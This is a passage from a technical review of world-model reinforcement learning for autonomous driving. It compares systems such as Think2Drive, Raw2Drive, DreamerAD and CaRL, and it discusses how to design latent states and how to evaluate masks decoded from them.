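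In one of the 39 scenario types, which is close to the junction example, a pedestrian walks into the lane from behind a parked vehicle. Think2Drive completed it without any offence in 98% of attempts. But its input comes from the simulator's records, which include pedestrians a camera couldn't see, so the result is probably weak evidence about hidden pedestrians.

Li and colleagues had to make several additions to the standard algorithm to get it to work. Early in training, the policy tended to learn to keep its distance, which works behind a braking car but not when merging into fast traffic. They therefore reset all the policy's weights to random values partway through training and kept the world model, which they could use to retrain the policy quickly. They also began with a warm-up on simple roads and drew half the training samples from the moments just before an episode ended. Performance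 fell the most when they left out the reset or the warm-up.

Think2Drive then tried to transfer its policy's skill to a car with ordinary sensors by training an imitation system on 200,000 frames of the policy's driving. On the paper's own benchmark of short routes, the imitation system scored 36.4 and the original policy scored 83.8.

Fitting the world model directly to camera images is the obvious alternative, but Zeng and Dong list unstable training and drift over long imagined drives among its usual problems. The answer of Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Raw2Drive*, is to train two world models. The first learns from privileged masks, much as in Think2Drive. The second receives images from several cameras and motion-sensor readings, and training pulls its internal states towards those of the first:

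$$\mathcal L_{\text{guide}} = \sum_t \beta_e \|e_t - \hat e_t\|^2 + \beta_h \|h_t - \hat h_t\|^2 + \beta_z D_{\mathrm{KL}}(z_t \,\|\, \hat z_t).$$

The hats mark the camera-based model, and $e_t$ is the encoder's output, a grid of features seen from above. The last term compares the distributions from which the two models draw $z$. Both models then continue from the same random draw. Otherwise one might predict that the pedestrian steps out and the other that the pedestrian stays put, and the loss would penalise the camera-based model for a difference due to chance.

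The privileged model also supplies the rewards for training the camera-based policy. Raw2Drive scored 83.5 this way on a ten-route development set, but only 46.6 when the camera model also had to learn to predict rewards. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to nearly identical frames that can carry very different rewards, such as those just before and after a crash. By contrast, the highway agent in Dreamer-SAC did better when reward and continuation errors helped to shape the latent state, with a return of 371 compared with 281 when they didn't. Dreamer-SAC splits the reward into three parts and predicts each separately, which may make the task easier, but neither paper tests whether this explains the difference.

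On Bench2Drive, Raw2Drive achieves a driving score of 71.36 and finishes 50.24% of routes without an offence. The best camera-based imitation systems in the comparison achieve a score of 64.22 and finish 35.01% of routes without an offence. Think2Drive, which receives exact positions as input, achieves 91.85 and 85.41% on the same two measures, so much of Raw2Drive's remaining shortfall comes from perception. In the emergency-braking scenarios, which are the closest to the pedestrian case, Raw2Drive succeeds in 60% of attempts and Think2Drive in 90%.

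Raw2Drive took 64 GPU-days to train on H800 processors. On the long Leaderboard 2.0 routes, it scored about 4 and completed less than a tenth of the distance. Yang and colleagues argue that these routes are a poor measure because a collision that blocks the road ends the test. The same rule applied to Think2Drive, which still completed 78% and 99% of the distance on the two sets of routes.

### Training without a reward, and training in video

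A world model can be useful even without a driving reward. *InDRiVE* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) first trains an agent on curiosity alone. Eight small networks each predict the next $z$, and the reward is the variance among their predictions. The predictions tend to be similar when the networks have been trained on many similar situations, so the policy gets the most reward where the world model has little data. A collision ends the episode and prevents the agent from reaching more new situations, which may be why such a policy learns to stay on the road at all.

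Khanzada and Kwon trained the agent for 500,000 steps in one CARLA town, about 14 hours of simulated driving, then froze it and tested it. On a loop with left and right turns, it succeeded in 65.2% of attempts in the training town and 64.8% in a town it had never seen. The policy receives no route commands, so completing a loop depends partly on whether it happens to take the correct turns. The test is also hard because touching a lane marking counts as failure. It is easier in other respects, because CARLA supplies an input image with every pixel correctly labelled by object type, and the throttle never exceeds 0.3.

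Khanzada and Kwon fixed the brake command at zero, so the car can slow down only by coasting. It could not make an emergency stop, no matter what the latent state contains about the pedestrian behind the van.

Another 10,000 steps with a reward for collision avoidance raised success on the same loop to 85.6% in the unseen town. An ordinary DreamerV3 agent, rewarded throughout the same total amount of driving, reached 78.0%. For lane following, the DreamerV3 agent did better in the training town (100% against 94.7%) but worse in the unseen one (83.4% against 88.4%). This suggests that exploring without a reward produces a world model less specific to one town, though the evidence comes from a single pair of towns.

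DreamerV3 trains its policy only on imagined drives, whereas Dreamer-SAC uses soft actor-critic, which lets it mix stored real steps with imagined ones. Dreamer-SAC takes a small camera image and 120 lidar distances as input, and was tested on a curved multi-lane highway in the MetaDrive simulator. After 40,000 real steps, it had an average return of 371.4, compared with 189.2 for DreamerV3 and 134.5 for soft actor-critic without imagined drives. On roads three times as long, it still had 1.56 collisions and 1.37 road departures per kilometre, or about one failure every 340 metres.

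In *DreamerAD*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) start from a *diffusion* world model, which generates video of real streets by removing noise from each frame in many small steps. At 100 steps, a frame takes about two seconds, far too slow for reinforcement learning. They retrained the network to take larger steps by teaching it to match the average of two half-sized steps in a single step, then doubling the step size and repeating. One step is then enough to produce a frame, and takes 0.03 seconds. Scores were practically the same with 1, 4 and 16 steps.

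The policy proposes trajectories, the world model predicts the features of the frames that would follow, and a separate network scores them. On NAVSIM v2, the trained policy scored 87.7 on the benchmark's extended score, *EPDMS*, which combines collisions, traffic lights, progress, lane keeping and comfort, up from 85.1 for the planner it started from. The reinforcement learning took eight hours on 32 GPUs, but the preparation took about eleven days, for a total of about 360 GPU-days, excluding the original video model.

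The scoring network learned from NAVSIM's own scoring program, so the policy trained on an estimate of something close to the benchmark score. This could explain part of the gain, although the training and test scenes were different.

### Why the scores do not form a ranking

| System | Input while driving | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think2Drive, Li and colleagues | exact positions | CARLA routes of 7–10 km | driving score 56.8 |
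| Raw2Drive, Yang and colleagues | cameras, motion sensors | Bench2Drive, routes of about 150 m | driving score 71.36 |
| InDRiVE, Khanzada and Kwon | correctly labelled image | two-turn loop in CARLA | 65.2% and 64.8% success |
| Dreamer-SAC, Li and colleagues | camera, lidar | highway curves in MetaDrive | return 371.4 |
| DreamerAD, Yang and colleagues | cameras | recorded scenes in NAVSIM v2 | 87.7 EPDMS |

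The first two rows have the same unit, but Raw2Drive is not the better driver. Driving scores fall as routes get longer because penalties multiply. In an example from Li and colleagues, a car that commits one offence every five kilometres, each with a penalty factor of 0.8, scores 80 on a five-kilometre route and 64 on a ten-kilometre one. Think2Drive scored 91.85, 83.8, 56.8 and 43.8 on four different sets of routes.

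The other units have even less in common. InDRiVE reports the percentage of attempts without any fault. The return in Dreamer-SAC depends on the reward formula, so doubling every reward would double the return. NAVSIM's standard procedure is open-loop, although DreamerAD calls it closed-loop, so a high EPDMS is weak evidence that the policy would recover from its own mistakes.

### When the policy exploits the model's errors

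A policy trained in a world model learns what works in that model. Suppose that pedestrians behind vans actually step out 10% of the time, but the stored drives contain few such cases and the world model generates them only 2% of the time. With the numbers above, driving on then has an imagined return of 305.1, compared with 290.9 for braking, so training shifts the policy towards driving on. On the road, this lowers the average return to 266.1.

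Such errors don't average out, because training selects actions for their high predicted returns and so favours any action whose return the model overestimates. The more thoroughly the policy is optimised, the more of these actions it finds. When this happens, the imagined return keeps rising while the real return stalls or drops.

Li and colleagues varied the horizon, the number of imagined steps, in Dreamer-SAC. With no imagined steps, the car learned to stand still and had a return of −2.6. Five steps gave the highest return, 371.4. At 20 steps, the critic's value estimates were highest, but the real return fell to 285.6. They also replayed stored action sequences through the world model and compared its predictions with what had happened. The average error in the predicted reward grew from 0.86 at the first step to 3.70 at the fifth.

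The result fits well with the policy exploiting errors in the world model, but the drop might instead come from the data mixture, because a longer horizon in this setup also increases the share of imagined data in each update. The world model also predicted crashes too often on the replayed drives. This pessimism does not rule out exploitation, because a replay tests actions from past drives, while the damaging errors concern actions that the policy comes to prefer later. A more direct check would start the current policy from the same latent states in the model and in the simulator, and compare the two returns.

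They also suspect exploitation in the DreamerV3 baseline, which drove at 40 km/h, against 25 km/h for Dreamer-SAC, and collided nearly twice as often per kilometre. They attribute this to its training on imagined drives alone. But when they removed the real data from Dreamer-SAC's policy updates, its return fell only from 371 to 348, still far above DreamerV3's 189, so most of the difference must have another source, perhaps the learning algorithm.

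Several methods reduce the effect of the world model's errors. Short horizons give errors less time to build up, and new drives with the current policy provide data to correct the model where it was wrong. Think2Drive samples the moments before an episode ends more often, so the model trains more on crashes. InDRiVE sends the car into situations where its predictors disagree, which fills gaps in the model earlier.

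DreamerAD's recordings are fixed, so it restricts the policy to trajectories that end within 10 metres lengthwise, 5 metres sideways and 20 degrees of where the human driver ended up. This keeps the policy in the region where the video model has data. When Yang and colleagues generated trajectories in two other ways, the paths were jerkier and the score dropped from 87.7 to 86.6 and 87.0.

At the junction, the restriction lets the policy practise an emergency stop only from recordings in which the human driver also slowed down sharply. If the driver passed the van at 8 metres per second, the recording ends four seconds later and 32 metres further on. A car that brakes hard instead stops after about 5 metres, far outside the permitted range. The same limits would affect a latent safety filter that relied on such a model.

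### What the learned model buys

The world model appears indispensable in Think2Drive's own comparison. When Li and colleagues replaced it with PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, the driving score on Leaderboard 2.0 fell from 56.8 to 0.7.

A year later Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, found nearly the reverse. Their agent is trained by PPO, has no world model and also sees privileged bird's-eye masks. On the longest6 v2 benchmark, with routes of one to two kilometres, it scored 64, while their reimplementation of Think2Drive scored about 7. Both teams had to build the rival method themselves, and both got a driver that barely works. The routes differ too, but gaps this large suggest that tuning matters at least as much as the choice between the two approaches.

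CaRL's success came largely from a simpler reward. Many driving rewards add up terms for speed, position and heading, which leaves loopholes. With one popular formula, Jaeger and colleagues saw cars wait at green lights, because standing at a red light earned a steady reward for having the correct speed, zero. Their own formula is

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_i - T,$$

where $RC_t$ is the percentage of the route completed in that step. Each factor $p_i$ drops below 1 during a minor offence such as speeding. A collision ends the episode and costs a small extra penalty $T$. There is only 100% of a route to collect, so waiting never pays.

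With small batches of experience per update, training with the simple reward gave a score of 21, compared with 34 for the popular formula. With batches four times as large, the simple reward's score rose to 38 and the popular formula's fell to 2. Large batches let many simulators run in parallel, and Jaeger and colleagues used this to collect 300 million steps, 30 times more than earlier work of this kind.

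Training CaRL took a week on eight A100 GPUs, or 56 GPU-days, compared with three for Think2Drive. The GPUs differ, but the world model clearly reduces the practice needed. It is less clear whether the model produces a better driver. Learned policies also don't always beat hand-written ones. On longest6 v2, a hand-written planner scored 73, nine points above CaRL, although it was given the upcoming scenario in advance.

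Using fewer simulator steps should help most when a car drives from camera images, because the simulator has to render those images at every step. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier model-free agent, MaRLn, that took about 50 million steps and 57 days to learn from raw sensor data and still drove worse than the imitation systems of its time. Dreamer-SAC's comparison also used sensor data, and PPO's return was only 65.5. But each method trained for just 40,000 steps, while CaRL's PPO trained for 7,500 times as many. No paper in this group trained a camera-based PPO agent for a number of steps close to CaRL's, so the advantage of a world model for camera-based driving remains untested at that scale.

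### How close these policies are to real roads

None of the five world-model agents controlled a real car in its published tests. Four drove in simulators, and DreamerAD planned on recordings. The survey *Is Sora a World Simulator?* (2024) identified the focus on simulation as a significant limitation of driving agents that combine world models with reinforcement learning. Work published since then has used real images in training but has not tested the resulting policy on the road.

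Raw2Drive shows one reason the step is hard. Its first world model needs the exact position of every road user and a detailed map. Outside a simulator, people would have to label these or a perception system estimate them, and any mistakes would pass into the camera-based model through the guidance loss. Yang and colleagues expect reinforcement learning for real cars to happen in simulators reconstructed from recorded streets, or in generated video as in DreamerAD.

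The other obstacle is the training cycle. It starts by driving with the current policy, which corrects errors in the learned model that the policy has learned to exploit. In CARLA, the simulation can be restarted after a wrong guess about the pedestrian, but on a real street a safety driver would have to catch the mistake. A team that trains only on recordings loses the correction that driving provides.

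## Choosing what the latent state keeps

A latent state of a few hundred numbers cannot hold everything the sensors deliver. What it keeps depends mainly on what the designer trains it to predict, which may be the camera image, a semantic mask, a list of named facts, the reward or some mixture of these. This choice affects how well the car drives and limits what anyone can later find in the latent state.

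### A red light four pixels in size

Suppose the junction with the parked van also has a traffic light. From 80 metres away, its lit lamp covers 2 by 2 pixels of a 64 by 64 camera image. RGB values run from 0 to 1, so a red pixel is (1, 0, 0) and a green one is (0, 1, 0). If the encoder drops the colour, and red and green are equally common, the decoder minimises its expected squared error by predicting the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 0). The squared error is then 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 per pixel, or 2 for the lamp's four pixels.

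If the sky fills half the image and the decoder draws it 0.05 too bright, the error grows by 2,048 × 3 × 0.05² ≈ 15.4, more than seven times the error from the lamp. When the latent state has too little room for both, pixel reconstruction therefore favours the exact shade of the sky over the colour of the lamp, although only the lamp determines whether the car should stop.

In *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) argue that, for this reason, an autoencoder would not work for city driving with traffic lights. They also found that the state of a light isn't visible at 84 by 84 pixels, a common image size in reinforcement learning, so they moved to 288 by 288. The 2020 agent's images were even smaller than 84 by 84, and no training signal can recover information missing from the image.

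Toromanoff and colleagues trained their encoder to predict labels instead of reconstructing pixels. The labels included the state of the traffic light, the type of object at each pixel and the car's position in its lane. They then froze the encoder and trained the policy on its output. The resulting agent won the camera-only track of the CARLA Challenge, a driving competition in the simulator. At first, the labelled images came from an autopilot that always stayed in the middle of the lane, and the encoder did poorly when the learning car strayed from it. They had to add images from shifted camera positions, so the choice of training scenes mattered as well as the choice of labels.

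### Driving from the mask

The 2020 agent's mask loss gives the latent state a target without sky or buildings. But its policy still reads a latent state that must also redraw the camera image. Gao, Mu and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance Sample Efficiency and Robustness of End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving*, separate the two jobs. Their agent, SEM2, has a Dreamer-type latent state $(h_t, z_t)$ that reconstructs the sensor images. A small network, the *semantic filter*, computes a second state $s^m_t$ from it, and the policy and critic read only this second state. The loss is

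$$-\ln p(x_t|h_t,z_t) - \ln p(m_t|s^m_t) - \ln p(r_t|s^m_t) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_t)\big).$$

The sensor images $x_t$ depend on the full latent state, while the mask $m_t$ and the reward $r_t$ depend on the filtered one. The filtered state has the same format as the original, so it can still contain information about the sky, but keeping that information does not improve the training objective.

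Gao and colleagues trained in a CARLA town with 100 other vehicles and tested on random stretches of road:

| Agent | Success | Collision | Left the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV2 with a mask decoder | 51.0% | 29.0% | 19.3% |
| SEM2, filter only | 64.7% | 26.3% | 8.0% |
| SEM2, filter and balanced sampling | 79.7% | 14.3% | 5.3% |

The filter mainly reduced lane departures. Balanced sampling, which trains the agent more often on the moments before a crash or a departure, reduced collisions much more than the filter did. In a separate comparison, DreamerV2 performed about the same with and without its mask decoder. The decoder made the latent state readable, but driving improved only when the policy had to use the state trained on the mask.

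The filter also helped in bad weather. All the agents trained at clear noon, and the tests added rain or a low sun, with speckled noise on the camera image. DreamerV2's average return fell by 13% in the rain and 16% under the low sun, while both SEM2 versions improved slightly.

Rain can matter to a driver, though, and in another test Gao and colleagues combined it with weaker brakes. At 70% braking efficiency, SEM2 without balanced sampling lost 14% of its return in rain and DreamerV2 lost 4%, although SEM2 still scored higher. They attribute SEM2's larger loss to the way this version keeps its distance from the car in front. No agent had trained with weak brakes, so the test can't show whether keeping information about rain in the latent state would have helped. To learn to brake earlier on wet roads, an agent would need training drives in which rain comes with longer stopping distances,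 so that rain helps predict the reward.

The same problem applies to the red light. SEM2's mask and reward both leave out traffic lights, as the 2020 agent's did. Even if the full latent state records the red light, training favours keeping that information in the filtered state only to the extent that it helps predict crashes or the movement of other cars.

### Predicting where everyone will go

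In *Increasing the Efficiency of Policy Learning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Kargar and Kyrki (2021) add to the mask of the present scene two pictures of the next two seconds, one showing the car's own path and the other showing the paths of other vehicles. Their encoder compresses a bird's-eye picture with 11 layers, including three for traffic lights, to 20 numbers. Three decoders then draw the present scene, the car's path and the other vehicles' paths. The recorded drives supply the future positions, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

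Predicting the car's path makes the colour of the traffic light affect many more pixels of the target than the lamp covers in the camera image. At 8 metres per second, the path over two seconds is a strip 16 metres long, which covers about 50 pixels at this picture's resolution. If the car stops for a red light, the strip shrinks to almost nothing.

Kargar and Kyrki froze the encoder and trained a policy on its output. They compared it with a policy whose encoder was trained only to redraw the scene, as in the 2019 roundabout agent. With 100 other cars in town, their encoder reduced crashes from 41% to 18.6% of attempts at a roundabout and from 40% to 22.4% at a five-way junction. It also reduced the rate of running red lights from 38.4% to 21%. In these tests, the policy chose only the speed and a conventional controller steered. When the policy also steered, it completed the roundabout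 in 5% of attempts.

The improved policy also received one extra number, the *hazard signal*:

$$h = -\tfrac12 \sum_i (\text{route}_i - \text{pred}_i)^2 + \text{constant}.$$

Here $\text{route}_i$ is pixel $i$ in the picture of the planned route, and $\text{pred}_i$ is the same pixel in the picture of the other vehicles' predicted paths. If the pictures are black and white, the sum counts the pixels that belong to exactly one of them. Suppose the route covers 200 pixels and the predicted paths cover 100. Without any overlap, the signal is −150, leaving out the constant. If 20 pixels overlap, it rises to −130, which indicates a conflict. But adding another car, whose 40-pixel path overlaps neither the route nor the other paths, brings it back to −150. The policy needs the other 20 numbers to tell these two cases apart.

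The crash rates above combine the effects of the decoders and the hazard signal, but the training curves show them separately. Predicting the other vehicles' motion helped more than predicting the car's own path, and doing both helped more than doing either alone. Adding the hazard signal helped further.

Some of the remaining red-light running may come from the reward, which subtracts 10 for passing a red light and adds 10 for each step driven at 10 metres per second. Unless cross traffic is likely to hit it, a car that waits for more than one step loses more reward than a car that drives through. A policy can follow this incentive even when its latent state records the light perfectly.

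### Adding motion and geometry as numbers

Named facts can also be plain numbers, so the size in the image of the things they describe doesn't matter. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains a DreamerV3-type latent state to predict 15 such numbers. Three give the car's distance to each edge of the lane and its angle to the lane. The other 12 give the relative position and speed of up to three nearby vehicles. The simulator supplies the correct values only during training. The encoder also receives five numbers that a real car can measure, including its own speed and rate of turn, so it doesn't have to infer them from images.

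On a MetaDrive road with straights and curves, the version with images alone succeeded in 17% of attempts. Predicting the 15 numbers raised this to 33%, and adding measurements of the car's own motion raised it to 49%. When Li and colleagues removed the predictors for the reward and the end of the drive from the full version, success dropped to 18%. Lane and vehicle geometry was evidently not enough on its own, which agrees with the earlier Dreamer-SAC result.

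The list doesn't include pedestrians or traffic lights. The image decoder may still preserve them, but only to the extent that reproducing their pixels accurately reduces the reconstruction error.

### Keeping only what affects the reward

Designers can use the reward to determine what the latent state keeps, instead of listing what matters themselves. In the underlying theory, two states are *bisimilar* if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are again bisimilar. Two views of the same street under different clouds are bisimilar, even if their pixels differ greatly. A *bisimulation metric* turns this yes-or-no relation into a distance.

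Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, train the encoder so that distances between latent states match this metric. For two stored moments $i$ and $j$, the encoder loss is

$$\Big(\|z_i - z_j\|_1 - |r_i - r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot|z_i,a_i),\, \hat P(\cdot|z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2.$$

The first term is the distance between the two latent states. Training moves this distance towards the difference in reward plus the discounted $W_2$ distance between the predicted next latent states. The method does not use an image decoder.

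Suppose the reward function subtracts 10 for running a red light. Two frames are identical except for the colour of the traffic light 80 metres ahead, and the current policy drives on in both. At 8 metres per second and ten steps per second, the rewards first differ after 100 steps. With a discount of 0.99, the latent states should then be about $0.99^{100} \times 10 \approx 3.7$ apart, regardless of how large the light appears in the image. The distance between two frames that differ only in their clouds should be zero.

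Flaws in the reward also become flaws in the encoder. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a CARLA highway, with a reward of one point per metre of progress minus 0.0001 points per newton-second of collision impulse. Hitting a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 8 metres per second produces an impulse of roughly 600 newton-seconds, so the penalty would be 0.06 points, which the car would earn back in 6 centimetres. The highway had no pedestrians, and the reward served only to compare encoders. In a city, an encoder trained with this reward would get almost no signal to distinguish an empty road from one with a pedestrian on it. If all rewards are equal, as they may nearly be before the first crash, the encoder can reduce its loss to zero by mapping every scene to the same point.

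A similar problem arises if the reward changes after training. Zhang and colleagues prove that the latent state also works for a new reward, provided the new reward depends only on factors that already affected the old one. If the old reward didn't depend on red lights, a team that later adds a penalty for running them can't count on the old encoder having recorded them.

A second theorem limits how much value the compression can lose. It uses a version of the metric that gives weight $1-c$ to immediate rewards and $c$ to the future. If the encoder merges states within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other, the best achievable value changes by at most

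$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-c)}.$$

With $\gamma = c = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the limit is 200, the same as the 2020 agent's penalty for a collision. Any error in the learned distances raises the limit, and the formula uses the largest error over all possible states, which nobody can measure for camera images.

In the highway test, the car had a 300-degree camera view and drove among 20 other vehicles. After 100,000 training steps, it covered 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for soft actor-critic on raw images and 107 for DeepMDP, a related method that predicts rewards and next latent states. It met the test's 100-metre success criterion in 24% of episodes, compared with 12% for soft actor-critic and 17% for DeepMDP. Its crashes were harder than DeepMDP's, although it drove much further. An otherwise identical agent that reconstructed images did poorly.

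Reconstruction does better when most of the image matters. SLAC, the model behind the 2020 agent, generally performed best on simulated robots with plain backgrounds, but fell behind when Zhang and colleagues put moving videos behind the robot. A street is more like the videos than the plain backgrounds, but Zhang and colleagues' method treats a few stacked images as the complete state of the world. It has no memory to keep track of a pedestrian whom a van has just hidden, a problem they leave to future work.

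Later work, such as *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), revises the metric itself. In *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Transformer-based Scene Representation Learning for Decision-making* (2022), Liu, Huang and colleagues avoid reconstruction in another way. They train the latent state to predict its own future values, and apply this method to several urban scenarios.

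### Making the latent state smaller

An *information bottleneck* limits how much information the latent state can hold, in the hope of keeping only the essentials. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Learning Generalizable Driving Policies from Restricted Latent Representations*, trained an autoencoder on a mixture of roundabouts, junctions and highway scenes, with noise added to the input. They then froze the encoder and trained a policy to choose manoeuvres such as accelerating or moving left. In a simple two-dimensional simulator, this policy had 47% fewer crashes and failed episodes than a policy that used the same network with uncompressed input.

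The size of the latent state was chosen by looking at reconstructions. With 16 numbers, some vehicles faded or vanished, while with 64 all of them remained, though some were faint. Because the training signal is still reconstruction, a small latent state first drops whatever adds least to the reconstruction error when omitted, whether or not it is dangerous.

Some of the selection happens before the encoder. In the input images, a vehicle appears fainter the more its speed along the road differs from the car's own. Toghi and colleagues intended this to emphasise traffic moving at a similar speed to the car, but it also makes a stationary van ahead of a fast car one of the faintest objects in the image.

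### One number for each concept

Many designers hope that each number in the latent state will represent one feature of the scene, such as the distance to the car ahead or the colour of the traffic light. This is usually called *disentanglement*. It has no agreed formal definition, but *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) describes the common idea that a change in one underlying factor of the scene should change one factor in the latent state.

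The best-known method, the *β-VAE*, changes one weight in the loss of a variational autoencoder:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The numbers in the latent state are usually independent of one another under the fixed distribution $p(z)$. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives the ordinary loss. A larger $\beta$ pushes these numbers harder towards independence and increases the penalty for keeping any information.

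If the decoder assumes noise with variance 1, dropping the red lamp's colour increases the reconstruction loss by half the squared error, which comes to 1. Recording which of two equally likely colours is showing adds at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the divergence, which is multiplied by $\beta$ in the total loss. The colour is therefore just worth keeping at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 4$, recording it adds at least 2.8 to the total loss, so training drops it.

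Independence also fails to single out the right numbers. Suppose that two independent factors with standard normal distributions generate the images: $z_1$, the gap to the car ahead, and $z_2$, the brightness of the day. Now define

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

These are also independent and standard normal, but each mixes gap and brightness. A decoder that first undoes the mixing produces the same images with the same probabilities, so the images contain no evidence about which pair is "real".

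Locatello and colleagues prove that such a mixed twin exists for any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, including distributions that a simple rotation would change. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that even infinitely many unlabelled images would not help. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that success is still possible in practice, since the architecture and the structure of real images may favour the unmixed version. The problem is probably worse in traffic, because its factors are not independent. Cars leave shorter gaps at low speed, so a penalty that favours independent numbers discourages storing gap and speed separately.

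Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven sets of simple images. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. They found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels, and no evidence that higher scores let a later model learn from fewer examples.

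Labels break the tie if a designer reserves the first number for the gap and penalises errors in reading the gap from it. Reading the gap from $z_1$ can give zero error, but $u_1$ alone leaves half the variance of the gap unexplained, so the unmixed version now has the lower training loss. The penalty ensures only that the reserved number contains the gap. Other numbers may contain it too, and the policy may read it from those. Features that a sparse autoencoder finds after training offer even less assurance, since *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) notes that they need not all match well-defined concepts.

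### Sixteen numbers for cars and sixteen for lanes

*On the Road with 16 Neurons* (Plebe and Da Lio, 2020) uses labels to train specific groups of latent numbers to represent cars and lane lines. Its encoder compresses a street image to 128 numbers. One decoder redraws the image from all 128, a second is trained to mark every car using only the first 16, and a third is trained to mark the lane lines using only the last 16. Cars and lane lines cover few pixels, so the loss gives those pixels extra weight, which would also help with the red lamp.

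Plebe and Da Lio measured the overlap between the marked and correct areas, divided by the total area the two cover. On computer-generated streets, this ratio was 0.77 for cars and 0.63 for lanes. A second version, which also had to predict the next frame, reached 0.80 and 0.71. They then compared the latent states for one scene in four kinds of light. The numbers for cars and lanes hardly changed in the predictive version but changed a lot in the first. Prediction over time seems to help separate objects from lighting, though they checked this only by looking at plots of a single scene.

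The 16 numbers jointly describe all the cars in view, so even here no single number means "car ahead". The other 96 can also encode the cars, because the image decoder uses all 112 numbers. Erasing the information about cars from the 16 might therefore leave it elsewhere in the latent state. The model also has no driving policy, so it provides no evidence on whether grouping the numbers this way helps or harms driving.

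Kargar and Kyrki trained a policy on a latent state of 20 numbers, but they say they don't try to solve disentanglement. They found that a smaller latent state mixed more information into each number, and that a larger one left most of its numbers unused.

### What readable concepts cost in driving performance

Adding named concepts did not make driving worse in studies that tested the same kind of agent with and without them. The mask decoder that Gao and colleagues added to DreamerV2 had no clear effect, while the lane and vehicle predictions of Li and colleagues raised success from 17% to 33%. With 100 cars in town, Kargar and Kyrki's additions raised success from 52% to 79.7% at the roundabout and from 59.4% to 75.7% at the junction. The hazard signal accounted for part of the gain.

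Most of these agents still drove badly, and concepts that help a weak agent may help a strong one less. The latent states also had enough room for both the concepts and other information. In a very small state, such as the 16-number one that omitted whole vehicles in Toghi and colleagues' work, each required concept would compete for space with information that the concepts don't cover.

None of these comparisons tests the stricter requirement that each concept be stored in its own number and nowhere else. This requirement could well make the policy worse, because it would lose any useful information that didn't fit the scheme, but these studies don't report how much worse.

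## Decoding the latent state into a map of the scene

If designers have trained the latent state to redraw a semantic mask, they can inspect it with the decoder used in training. The decoder can draw a mask for any moment of a test drive, and an engineer can compare that mask with the true scene. Chen and colleagues rely mainly on such masks to show that their 2020 agent is interpretable.

The procedure has four steps.

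1. The finished policy drives in the simulator, and the software saves the sensor images, the latent state, the action and the true mask at every time step.
2. The decoder turns each saved latent state into a mask.
3. The software compares each decoded mask with the true one.
4. For each crash, an engineer goes back through the last few seconds and looks for the first frame in which the decoded mask omits or misplaces whatever the car hit.

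The software has to save the latent state the policy acted on. The encoder samples at random, so running it again on the same images would give a somewhat different latent state.

The 2020 agent's mask shows the route in blue, other road users as green boxes and the car itself as a red box. Chen and colleagues found that the decoded masks located surrounding vehicles accurately in randomly chosen frames. The masks also showed junctions that were not directly visible in the sensor images. The route is probably the easiest part to reproduce, since it is already drawn in the lidar image that the encoder receives.

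### What an average error of 0.032 hides

Chen and colleagues also measured the average difference between decoded and true masks:

$$e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\mathrm{sum}(|\hat m_i - m_i|)}{W \times H \times C}.$$

Here $\hat m_i$ is the decoded mask and $m_i$ the true one, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. The width $W$ and height $H$ are both 64 pixels, and $C = 3$ is the number of colour values per pixel. Over $N = 10{,}000$ frames the result was 0.032, which the researchers take as a sign of high accuracy.

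Each mask has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values. Suppose the decoder draws empty road in place of a car that covers 4 by 8 pixels. The error grows by 32 / 12,288 ≈ 0.003 if the road and the car differ by 1 in a single colour value, and by 96 / 12,288 ≈ 0.008 if they differ by 1 in all three. Omitting this car therefore raises the error by at most a quarter of its average.

The published error of 0.032 could come from a decoder that leaves out every other vehicle or from one whose masks look correct to a person. In a frame with four other cars, the first decoder would have an error between 0.010 and 0.031 if it drew the road, the route and the car itself perfectly. The second would have an error of about 0.03 if every colour value in its mask were off by 8 levels out of 255, which a person wouldn't notice.

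Pedestrians have little effect on the error. If a car 4.5 metres long spans 8 pixels, each pixel covers about 56 centimetres, and a pedestrian fills roughly one. Leaving the pedestrian out adds at most 0.00024 to the error, less than a hundredth of the average.

### Counting objects instead of pixels

A better test is to check whether each road user appears in the mask, and where. Software can collect the green pixels, treat each connected group as one object and compare each group's centre with the simulator's list of true positions. It must first separate vehicles that touch in the mask.

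The matching rules can come from *nuScenes* (2019), a dataset of real drives with a widely used detection test. The test counts an object as found if its predicted centre is within 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 metres of the true centre on the ground, depending on the limit used, though the smallest limit is smaller than one pixel of this mask. Measuring the overlap of the two shapes would be too strict for pedestrians and bicycles, because a small shift can reduce their overlap to zero.

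*Recall* is the share of real objects that the mask contains:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{objects found}}{\text{objects found} + \text{objects missed}}.$$

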